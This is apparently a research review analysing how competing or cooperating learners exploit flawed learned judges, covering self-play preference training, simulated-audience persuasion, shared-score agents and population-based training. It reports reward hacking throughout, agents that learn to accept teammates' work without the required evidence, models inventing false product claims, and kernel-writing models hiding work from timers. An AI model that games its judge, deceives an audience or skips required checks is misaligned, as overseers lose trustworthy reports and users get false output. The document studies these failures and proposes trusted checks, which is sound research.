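A and B each win more often by exploiting, whatever the other does, so training pushes them towards the bottom right of the table, where both exploit. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each make the choice that is better for them and both end up worse off. Here, though, the learners end up no worse off, because each wins half the time both at the start and at the end. The people who wanted accurate summaries bear the whole loss, and nothing in the reward trains the learners to stop exploiting.

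Two learners' win rates against each other can stay steady while both come to exploit the judge fully. Suppose both move a tenth of their effort to the exploit in each of ten rounds. Each wins 50% of the time in every round, while true quality falls from 1 to 0. When the same judge compares successive versions of a learner, each new version beats the one before it 52.5% of the time, and the last beats the first 73% of the time. Ten rounds of real improvement could produce the same figures, so only a trusted check can distinguish improvement from exploitation.

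Playing against a copy of itself also maintains a learner's incentive to exploit. Suppose the exploit scores 5 points more than honest work instead of 1. When the two sides are even, moving 1% of effort to the exploit adds about 1.25 percentage points to the win rate. A learner that has moved almost all its effort wins 99% of the time against a rival that stays honest, so moving the last 1% adds only about 0.03 percentage points. If the rival is a copy that has moved just as much effort, the sides are even and moving the last 1% again adds about 1.25 percentage points.

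Since only the difference between scores counts, a bias that favours both learners equally might seem harmless. As with a single learner, that is true only if the learners cannot choose it, as with a bias towards sports stories when both summarise the same story. A bias towards confident wording also cancels once both summaries are confident, but by then it has done its damage. Write q for a summary's quality and b for the judge's bias in its favour. A's chance of winning depends on

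(q of A + b of A) − (q of B + b of B)

When the two biases are equal, they cancel in this difference. But A's training depends on the effect of changing only A's wording, which does not cancel.

### Comparison and examination

In this contest, the judge compares the learners' work, but neither learner examines the other's, so neither can expose a flaw in it. For B to expose a flaw in A's work, B must be able to read that work, and the judge must read B's criticism before deciding.

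The model can include this. Suppose B works honestly and exposes A's exploit with probability c, and that the judge gives an exposed exploit a score of 0. A then wins 27% of the time when B exposes the exploit and 73% of the time when B misses it:

P(A wins) = 0.73 × (1 − c) + 0.27 × c

If B catches one exploit in five, A wins 64% of the time by exploiting. If B catches four in five, A wins only 36% of the time and does better by working honestly. A breaks even when B catches half. This calculation assumes that B's criticisms are true, but under a constant-sum reward B also gains from false accusations that the judge believes.

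Kenton and colleagues' debate uses examination, because Bob criticises Alice's solution before the judge gives a verdict. Comparison alone does not provide this protection. In their experiments, learners exploited a judge faster when it compared answers in pairs.

### Copies of one policy and a preference model

Several methods for training language models set up a contest in which policies are rewarded by comparing their responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. The policy that produced the first response receives that probability as its reward, and the other policy receives 1 minus it. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

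One reason to compare responses directly is that people's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer response 2 to response 1, two-thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 2. Giving each response a single score can't reproduce these preferences. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, which Munos and colleagues consider fairer to people who disagree than always giving the same one.

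They also suggest that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. One reason to doubt this is that the contest's equilibrium depends on the preference model's outputs, including its errors. If the model prefers an exploit to honest work 73% of the time, the equilibrium is to always exploit. Munos and colleagues do guard against such errors by penalising policies that move far from the starting model, where the preference model may be less accurate.

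Munos and colleagues' best-performing method also changes the opponent to a blend of the current policy and the starting one. They tested it on summaries, using PaLM 2, a large language model, to compare the results. PaLM 2 chose the summaries of a policy trained against a blend with a small share of the starting model over those of a policy trained by pure self-play 59% of the time. It chose the summaries of a policy trained only against the starting model over those of the self-play policy just 21% of the time. A possible explanation is that a policy soon has little left to gain in a contest against a weak, fixed opponent, but Munos and colleagues did not test it. PaLM 2's choices also cannot show whether any of the policies exploited the preference model, because PaLM 2 may share the preference model's errors.

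Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, run the contest in rounds, with a single learner playing against its previous version. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a small preference model called PairRM estimates how often each would beat the previous version's responses. The update aims for

log(new probability / old probability) = η × (win rate − ½)

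where η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, a response that wins 80% of the time becomes e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely.

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses contain an exploit that beats honest responses 73% of the time. The exploit's win rate stays 23 percentage points above that of an honest response however common the exploit becomes, so with a step size of 1, each round multiplies the odds of exploiting by e^0.23, or about 1.26. The exploit's share reaches half after about 20 rounds and 99% after about 40, while the policy's win rate against a copy of itself stays at 50%.

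Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and measured progress on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for answer length, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. They also reported consistent gains on other benchmarks, where rival methods trained on PairRM's preferences tended to decline.

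Two later studies found limits to these gains. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (*RSPO*, 2025) extended the Mistral training to nine rounds, and the win rate peaked in the third. When they added penalties for moving away from the starting model, the third-round result rose from 28.5% to 35.4%. They suspect the later decline came from over-optimising an inaccurate preference model. Repeated prompts are another possible cause, because they had split the prompts into three sets, one for each round, and later rounds presumably reused them.

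*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in PairRM, which often gives a confident preference between two answers that mean almost the same thing. Random preferences of this kind would mostly add noise, but if they consistently favour some trivial feature, the learner can adopt it. Over three rounds of ordinary self-play with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 31.7% to 38.8%, while scores fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench. The paper calls the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, which is too strong for a fall of 1.2 points, and the Mistral model's scores rose on both of those benchmarks.

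Their remedy includes moving PairRM's verdict towards a tie when two answers are similar:

corrected win rate = ½ + (1 − similarity) × (win rate − ½)

The correction turns a 95% win between answers with a similarity of 0.9 into a 54.5% win. With this change and a second one that keeps the model's internal representations of the two answers apart, the Llama model's Arena-Hard score rose from 30.0 to 31.5 over the three rounds. The corrected contest is still constant-sum, so the improvement came from changing what it rewards, not how it divides the reward.

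Both studies measured quality with benchmarks scored by other language models. Their results are consistent with exploitation of PairRM, but can't show how much occurred without a trusted check.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured more directly what a learner gives up to win comparisons. They trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages from the same source, such as a product description, and a simulated audience of 20 people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each run had only one learner because both messages came from the same model.

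GPT-4o measured harm by comparing messages with their sources and flagging problems such as false claims. The table gives results for the second version. The win rates are against the untrained model, and the other figures are the share of messages flagged before and after training.

| Task and problem | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: flagged | Llama: win rate | Llama: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
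| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. No rival seller was there to point this out to the audience. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, nine of the ten rates rose.

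Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and Llama's rate on the same task fell. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different runs. Deception rose only 5.7% in the run with the 6.3% sales gain. When El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, by 18% and 19% of their starting rates. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

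The audience is a learned judge, so the study is directly relevant to how such judges fail. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), almost the same rate as the audience simulated by GPT-4o mini. The false claims count as exploits only if the developer wants honest sales rather than sales alone, because the judge did not measure honesty.

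The study offers weaker evidence about competition itself, because El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on messages the audience rated one at a time. Training for approval without a rival might have done just as much harm.

### Agents that share one score

Shared rewards create a different problem, because an agent that objects to a teammate's work lowers its own reward. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) study this in *PROVE*, using a game of ten episodes. In each episode, two agents solve separate tasks, exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But the logs run to thousands of characters and each agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

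Both agents receive the same score, which awards 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. The work is correct about 87% of the time, so accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. Two agents that follow the rule together average 2.6 points per episode, while two that break it average 17.4. An agent that insists on the log therefore lowers its partner's score as well as its own.

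The agents kept private notes from one episode to the next, but their weights did not change during the game. In the first episode, no agent accepted work without the log. After rejecting work that turned out to be correct, an agent usually concluded in its notes that the rule should be relaxed. By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted work without the log at least once. Over the whole game, both agents did so in 65% of episodes. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, though it requires no agreement, since each agent can learn the same lesson from the score alone.

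An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting incorrect work. If the other agent's work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen still earns more on average whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

For rejection to be the better choice, the penalty must exceed about 11 points at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95, and 196 at p = 0.99. As agents become more reliable, it becomes harder to deter unchecked approval by penalising its rare failures.

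Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward for following the evidence. Without the log, an agent lost 1 point for accepting work and earned 0 for rejecting it. With the log, it earned 1 point for a correct verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. After 192 training games of six episodes each, the collusion rate in ten-episode games fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%. The trained agents still saw the old shared score during play. When one of them played with an untrained partner, it accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

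The agents used the same weights to solve tasks and to review them, so training one role could damage the other. Luo and colleagues tested a version that did not reward the agents for solving their own tasks. After four updates, this version solved 80.8% of tasks and colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 86.7% and 8.3% for the full method.

This is indirect evidence about learned judges, because programmed checks of correctness supplied the score. The agents broke a rule that the score did not measure, but they did not deceive the checks, and most of the work they accepted was correct. The same incentive exists with a learned judge, since a team that shares its score also loses reward when one member questions another's work. The remedy may apply less well, because it needs a check outside the agents' control that the evidence arrived, and Luo and colleagues exclude rules whose evidence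 takes judgement to assess. The remedy also changed both what the agents earned points for and how the points were divided, so the experiment can't show that a different division alone would have worked.

### Dividing a weak judge's score

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored "Private" Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, tested the division of reward with a learned judge. Park trained teams of three learners to solve programming problems in a group chat. Each learner was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its own trainable add-on. The judge, a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama model, read the chat and the code and gave a score from 0 to 1. Park did not show the judge the unit tests, but ran them separately as a trusted check.

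Park compared three ways of dividing the score. In the first, every learner received the team's score. In the second, the judge graded each learner individually. The third used counterfactual credit, which estimates how much one learner's contribution changed the team's score. To calculate it, Park replaced that learner's contribution with a fresh attempt, left the others as they were and had the judge score the result. If the team's score falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the learner's credit is 0.3, and if it stays at 0.8, the credit is zero.

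The table shows results on 50 new problems after 240 training steps, averaged over five runs. The judge–truth gap, shown with its standard error, uses the judge's average score instead of the share of answers it accepts.

| Reward | Passed the tests | Judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, own score | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared score | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
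| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

Shared scores and individual grades led to the same gap. There is some reason to expect this, since both schemes reward a learner for code that only looks right and neither rewards a teammate for pointing this out. The results don't show that teams exploit a judge more than a single learner does, because the 0.09 difference between the shared-score team and the single learner is smaller than its standard error of about 0.11.

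Training may not account for all of the gap. The judge was lenient, giving failed code an average score of 0.61 and working code 0.73. Park reports results on the new problems after 120 and 240 steps but none for the untrained teams. Between those steps, the gap under individual grades fell from 0.31 to 0.25.

The small gap under counterfactual credit is harder to explain, because this rule still rewards any contribution that raises the judge's score. If a reassuring comment lifts the score from 0.6 to 0.8 while the code stays the same, the learner that wrote it gets a credit of 0.2. The rule may have kept the gap small partly by weakening the training. Park multiplied each learner's credit by an advantage that the whole team shared, and counterfactual credits are often close to zero, which would make the updates smaller. But the share of training problems solved rose by 0.13 under this rule,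 nearly as much as the 0.15 under the shared score. Comparing the rules with updates of equal size would help settle the question, as would testing other pairs of models, since Park tested only one pair.

Counterfactual credit can also penalise an honest objection. If one learner points out that a teammate's code fails, and this lowers the judge's score from 0.8 to 0.2, the objector gets a credit of −0.6. With a shared score, the whole team loses 0.6. Under either rule, the objection increases the objector's reward only if it leads the team to repair the code and the judge then scores it above the original 0.8.

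## Whether more learners find a judge's flaws sooner

An exploit earns no reward until some learner produces it, however developers divide the reward. A group of learners might produce one sooner than a single learner would, because the group tries more things. Its members may also try different things, because they start from different weights or train on different samples. If they compete, competition pushes each one toward whatever wins, including output that wins only because the judge is wrong.

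Whether more learners find a judge's flaws sooner depends on whether "sooner" means in fewer training rounds or with fewer samples, the responses that learners write and the judge scores. Rounds matter to a developer who is waiting for a result, and samples matter to one who is paying for it. Adding learners can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed to find a flaw without reducing the number of samples.

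### Rounds and samples

Suppose a learner has a 1% chance in each round of producing a particular exploit. It will need 100 rounds on average. With eight independent learners, the chance that at least one produces the exploit in a given round is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7%

so the average wait falls to about 13 rounds. But eight learners use eight times as many samples per round. If each writes 256 responses a round, the group writes about 26,500 responses before the exploit appears, compared with 25,600 for the single learner. The group's total is slightly higher because all eight learners finish the round in which one of them succeeds.

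A single learner can also find a flaw in fewer rounds by writing more responses in each. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems for a flawed programmed grader. In most runs, the flaw was that a model could supply its own test function and pass by making the test too easy. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the responses exploited the grader. Raising the number of responses per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make onset earlier. But each step at 64 uses four times as many samples as at 16, so the change reduces the total number of samples only if onset comes in less than a quarter as many steps.

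Dividing a fixed number of samples among several learners can even delay discovery. The arithmetic above assumes a learner's chance of finding the exploit never changes, but training changes what a learner writes. Suppose the exploit becomes possible only after 50 rounds of training and then has a 1% chance per round. One learner needs 150 rounds on average. Eight learners need about 63 rounds each, or 504 in total, so they use more than three times as many samples. Exploits with several parts may well develop like this. Liu and colleagues observed one such exploit, a response that combined a refusal, an invented policy and praise for the refusal.

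Separate learners also can't pool their rewards. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a programmed checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. After training, an average of 16% of the network's accepted output was wrong when all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, compared with 2.5% when each problem had a different one. Sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference when each problem had separate weights, which shows that shared weights had allowed a reward on one problem to strengthen the same mistake on others. By the same logic, a general exploit might take hold faster in one learner that receives all the rewards than in eight learners that each receive an eighth of them.

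The calculation for eight learners also assumes that joining a group doesn't change an individual's chance of finding the exploit. Some evidence from agents with fixed weights supports this. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, whose instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. The extra sentence seems to explain the difference, because 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid added it to their instructions, and 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when Vaid removed it.

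In a later experiment, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated before seeing others' work, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. These rates are too close to show that team size affects how often an individual agent cheats. But a larger team is still more likely to include at least one agent that cheats. If each agent independently has a 2 in 159 chance of cheating, that probability is about 8% for a team of 7 and 96% for a team of 256.

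### How alike the learners are

Eight learners that made identical attempts in the same order would take as long as one learner to find a flaw, and would use eight times as many samples. In practice, copies of a model differ at least by chance, because they sample different responses. In Li and colleagues' experiment, ten runs had the same settings but different random seeds, and the share of accepted output that was wrong at the end ranged from 2% to 56%. For each of eight settings, Deng and colleagues compared two sets of five runs and found that the median onset of exploitation differed between the sets by 24% on average. Chance alone can therefore make the earliest of several runs start exploiting the judge much sooner than a typical run.

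Copies of one base model vary less in which exploits they can find than learners from different base models do. Suppose half of all base models have a 2% chance per round of producing a certain exploit and the other half never produce it. Eight copies of one base model find the exploit in about 7 rounds on average if that model can produce it, and never find it otherwise. With eight learners from unrelated base models, the chance that none can produce it is only 1 in 256, and if four can, the group needs about 13 rounds on average. In this example, diversity makes the group more likely to find the exploit eventually, though not faster than eight copies of a model that can produce it.

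Models trained from different base models aren't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Across the 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, these three models are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasters.

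Some of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because an unlikely outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. This also affects human forecasters, yet other research finds that their errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3. The larger problem is that similar mistakes in finished models don't prove that the models would try similar things during training.

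A measure based on repeated samples could test this more directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer a question five times and compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other, which gives 25 pairs. It then divides the number of pairs that share the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Suppose model A gives the wrong answer "C" three times and the right answer twice, while model B gives "C" twice, another wrong answer, "D", once, and the right answer twice. Six of the 25 pairs match on "C", and 21 contain at least one wrong answer, so the agreement is 6/21, or about 29%. Researchers could apply the same calculation to exploits to see whether two learners tend to find the same errors in the judge.

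Diversity among learners may matter little when a judge has obvious weaknesses, as with the judges that all three of Liu and colleagues' base models came to exploit. It should matter more when an error is hard to reach.

Developers can also reward learners for being different, for example by dividing the reward for a pattern among the learners that use it. Suppose eight learners can each use an exploit worth 8 points or another worth 5. They all prefer the first if the reward isn't divided. If it is, and five learners use the 8-point exploit while three use the 5-point one, they earn 1.6 and about 1.7 points each, and none can gain by switching. The group now exploits both errors, which makes both easier to find with a trusted check. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a biological parallel, in which a trait that helps only while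 it is rare keeps a population varied.

A search can get stuck without some pressure toward novelty. In *SPELL* (2025), one language model writes questions about documents, answers them and checks the answers. In early trials, the questioner tended to repeat similar, trivial questions about the same document, because its goal was for the answerer to succeed. More rounds of the same search would mostly have produced more of these questions. Part of the fix was to show the questioner recent questions and new documents, and ask for something new and harder.

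### What rivalry adds

A constant-sum contest between learners can reward an exploit only after one of them has produced it. Even then, the contest may add less than it seems to, because a single learner's responses often already compete with one another. Competition more clearly helps learners discover exploits when a rival changes the situation a learner faces.

The best-known example is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in an area with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when any were visible, while the seekers got the opposite. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders learned to put the ramps out of reach. Seekers then discovered a flaw in the simulated physics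 that let them move a box while standing on it, and they used it to "surf" to the shelter. Hiders responded by locking the boxes in place beforehand. Surfing is useful mainly against hiders who have a shelter and have dealt with the ramps, so the hiders' progress made the flaw more useful to the seekers.

The number of learners mattered less than how varied the surroundings were. In the standard version, all the players shared the same weights, so there was only one learner. Giving each player its own weights increased the number of samples needed. Games with one player on each side still went through all six stages of strategy, but games in less varied surroundings went through fewer.

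OpenAI's summary of the project also reports that larger batches greatly shortened the time the players took to learn to defend against ramps. At batch sizes of 32,000 and above, batch size had little effect on the number of games needed, but with batches of 8,000 and 16,000, the players never reached this stage within the games allowed. Splitting one large batch among many learners could therefore leave each with too little data to make progress.

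Baker and colleagues also trained players without opponents, rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar states. These players moved objects around with no apparent purpose. The comparison suggests that competition can direct exploration where a reward for novelty doesn't. But the study doesn't report whether the players without opponents found any physics flaws, so it doesn't show that competition was necessary for finding them.

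Older experiments show that a search can find such flaws without an opponent. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories, chosen from 90 submissions, about digital evolution, in which a program repeatedly makes altered copies of the candidates that do best. In one, simulated creatures earned a higher score for moving faster over the ground, and they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In another, a system for repairing faulty code made a sorting program return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. The candidates competed only to be copied, and none had to respond to another's moves.

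One story does involve opponents. In a 1997 contest for programs that played a form of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often evolution finds a flaw or whether it finds one sooner when there are opponents. In all these cases, including hide-and-seek, the flaw was in code that somebody had written.

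More recent experiments use learned judges, but most don't compare results with and without a rival learner. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" to search a frozen reward model for weaknesses, while a separate "Auditor" learns to detect its exploits. A Hacker trained to exploit programming tasks also became more sycophantic, without being directly rewarded for it. This suggests that one dedicated searcher may find several kinds of error, but it doesn't show whether several searchers would find them sooner.

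In Kuba and colleagues' self-play, the Challenger is rewarded when the Solver scores badly, so it could also earn reward by writing nonsense that the Solver can't answer. Competition can therefore lead learners to useless output as well as to the judge's errors. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the Challenger from writing nonsense.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in games where cheating could be verified. In two-player games, the rate of cheating depended mainly on which model was playing, and changing the description of the opponent made little difference. This doesn't rule out an effect of competitive training, because describing an opponent in a prompt is different from giving a model a reward that depends on beating one.

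### Choosing the best of many attempts

Extra training runs also make developers more likely to deploy an exploit if they keep the highest-scoring model, even when no single run searches any faster. Suppose each run independently has a 10% chance of ending with an exploit, and a model with the exploit always scores higher than one without it. A developer who trains one model has a 10% chance of deploying the exploit. A developer who trains eight and keeps the highest scorer has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

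Something similar can happen when many developers face the same evaluation. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A version of the Bradley–Terry formula turns the votes into a score for each model. The judges here are people rather than a learned model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release.

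Choosing the highest score inflates the result even if every model is identical. If random error in the scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher of two identical models' scores will be about 6 points too high on average. The highest of 10 scores will be about 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice. It scored 1052 under one name and 1069 under another, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The difference was within the margin of error, so publishing only the higher score would mislead. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. It is unclear how much entering many versions is likely to help, because the paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

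An exploit keeps working when the test is repeated, while a lucky score tends to disappear. Singh and colleagues also studied a more lasting advantage, learning what the evaluation rewards. When they raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. Testing more versions also provides more of this data. When the team went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

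The higher win rate may partly reflect better answers to the kinds of questions Arena users ask, so it isn't proof of exploitation. Several members of the team also worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the results. Still, the experiment shows how repeated entries can help a developer even if no single model searches more efficiently.

### A comparison with equal samples

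An experiment to isolate the effect of competition would need three conditions with the same frozen judge, starting model, learning rate and total number of samples. In the first, a single learner would use all the samples. In the second, eight learners with separate rewards would use an eighth each. The third would be the same as the second, except that the learners would compete in pairs for a constant-sum reward. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of the number of learners, and comparing the last two would show the effect of competition. The learners should not see or criticise each other's work, because copying and criticism could also change the result.

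The experiment should measure the total number of samples before the first exploit. For instance, experimenters could use a trusted check to find when the judge's false-positive rate on any learner's output first rises 20 percentage points above its starting level. Deng and colleagues use a threshold of half of all responses, which comes later and measures when an exploit takes over. The single learner could use its extra samples in larger batches or in more rounds, and the experiment should try both because batch size mattered in hide-and-seek.

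The experiment would also need many runs. If the wait for an exploit is as random as in the 1%-per-round example, each condition needs about 33 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference. The analysis also has to include runs that end without an exploit, because leaving them out would make the wait seem shorter than it is.

No published run of this test was found, which is only weak evidence that nobody has done one. Park's project compared teams with a single learner, but it measured the gap between the judge's scores and the truth after a fixed number of steps, not how long the first exploit took to appear.

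The nearest comparison is Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which trained a solver against the same frozen judge with and without a critic. The solver exploited the judge sooner without the critic, the opposite of what the argument from rivalry predicts. But the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. If the solver's progress per step were proportional to both, these differences alone could make an exploit take about eight times as many steps.

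Adding the critic also introduced a second role but not a second learner. The critic could point out mistakes to the judge, so the delay may have come from criticism rather than from splitting the reward. Without a word limit, the critic also learned to win by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text. Training the solver alone at the debate's learning rate, with half the usual batch size, would at least show how much of the delay came from slower training.

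## How an exploit passes through weights, selection and training data

Once one learner has found an exploit, others may inherit it through training rather than discover it themselves. This can happen when developers overwrite one learner's weights with another's, train several roles on the same weights, or train a learner on text that describes or contains the exploit. Agents can also copy an exploit by reading each other's work, with no change to their weights.

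### Inheritance or rediscovery

Learners that use the same exploit may each have found it alone, as Liu and colleagues' three base models did. Some cases are harder to classify. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The model learned to hide work from the timer, defer computation until after the timing, and reuse stored results. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports the same three kinds of exploit in AI agents that optimise kernels. The agents may have found these exploits independently, but descriptions of them had been public for months and may have been in the training data of the agents' underlying models.

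The best evidence that a learner inherited an exploit is a record of which learner copied which, along with saved weights that show whether the source used the exploit before it was copied. Developers can also repeat the training without copying and count how many learners still develop the exploit. Shared details are another clue, provided that the judge doesn't reward them. If two kernels contain the same exploit and the same misspelt comment, one probably derives from the other. The word "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories would be weaker evidence, because the same reward model could lead a second learner to use it independently.

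### Copying the best learners

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that Xu and colleagues later adapted for language models. Each learner trains for a while and then gets a score. In one version, a learner in the bottom 20% replaces its weights and settings with those of a random learner in the top 20%. It then multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and resumes training. Jaderberg and colleagues call the copying step "exploit", a term unrelated to exploiting a judge.

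Fast copying is an advantage when one learner happens on a good strategy, because the others soon receive its weights and the whole population benefits. If a learner happens on an error in the reward model, copying spreads the exploit in the same way.

Suppose 20 learners train against one frozen judge, whose scores are also used for selection. In each round, each of the bottom four learners copies one of the top four at random. One learner has an exploit that always puts it at the top, and no other learner finds the exploit by itself. In the first round, one of the top four has the exploit, so each of the bottom four has a one in four chance of copying it, and on average one does. In the second round, two of the top four have it, and on average two more learners copy it. From then on, all of the top four have it, so every copy includes it.

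| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners with the exploit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |

These counts assume that every random draw comes out at its average. When the draws vary, there is a 32% chance that nobody copies the exploit in the first round, and the exact average number of learners with the exploit is about 7.2 after three rounds and 10.9 after four. Without copying, the exploit would spread much more slowly. If each of the other 19 learners had a 1% chance per round of discovering it, only about one of them would have it after six rounds.

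Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their populations, and in both, every final member descended from a single initial learner. An exploit that this founder had could have reached the entire population. But common ancestry doesn't prove that an exploit was inherited, because it can also arise after the branches have separated.

An exploit only has to lift the policy using it into the top group, which is easiest when honest attempts score low. *Kevin* (2025) describes a similar effect in a single learner that wrote kernels. Early experiments used small models that often failed at the task, so cheating outputs were probably the only ones that earned a reward, and training reinforced them disproportionately. Selection also depends only on current scores. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls this process greedy and says it can reduce performance later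 in training. An honest learner that improves slowly may have its weights replaced before it can overtake an exploiter.

### What slows the spread

Developers can keep the judge for training but use a trusted check for selection. If the exploit lowers true quality enough to put the learner using it in the bottom four, the next selection step erases it. If the exploit has no effect on rank, the number of learners with it stays at one on average, because the learner using it is as likely to be overwritten as copied. The check can even spread an exploit if the learner using it is also the most accurate, since copying transfers all of the weights together. The judge also keeps rewarding the exploit between selection steps, so new exploiters can appear. Because the check that picks survivors is now part of training, developers need a separate one for auditing.

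A toy problem from Jaderberg and colleagues shows how much a sound selection measure can help. Two learners each control two numbers, which start at 0.9, and true quality is 1.2 minus the sum of their squares. One learner's training reward counts only the first number, and the other's counts only the second. When they train separately, each learner brings one number to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, so both end with a quality of 1.2 − 0.81, or about 0.4. When the weaker learner periodically copies the stronger one's numbers and slightly changes its direction of training, they reach the maximum of 1.2. Selection by true quality could combine the learners' progress because their rewards had different flaws, whereas learners that share a judge also share its flaws.

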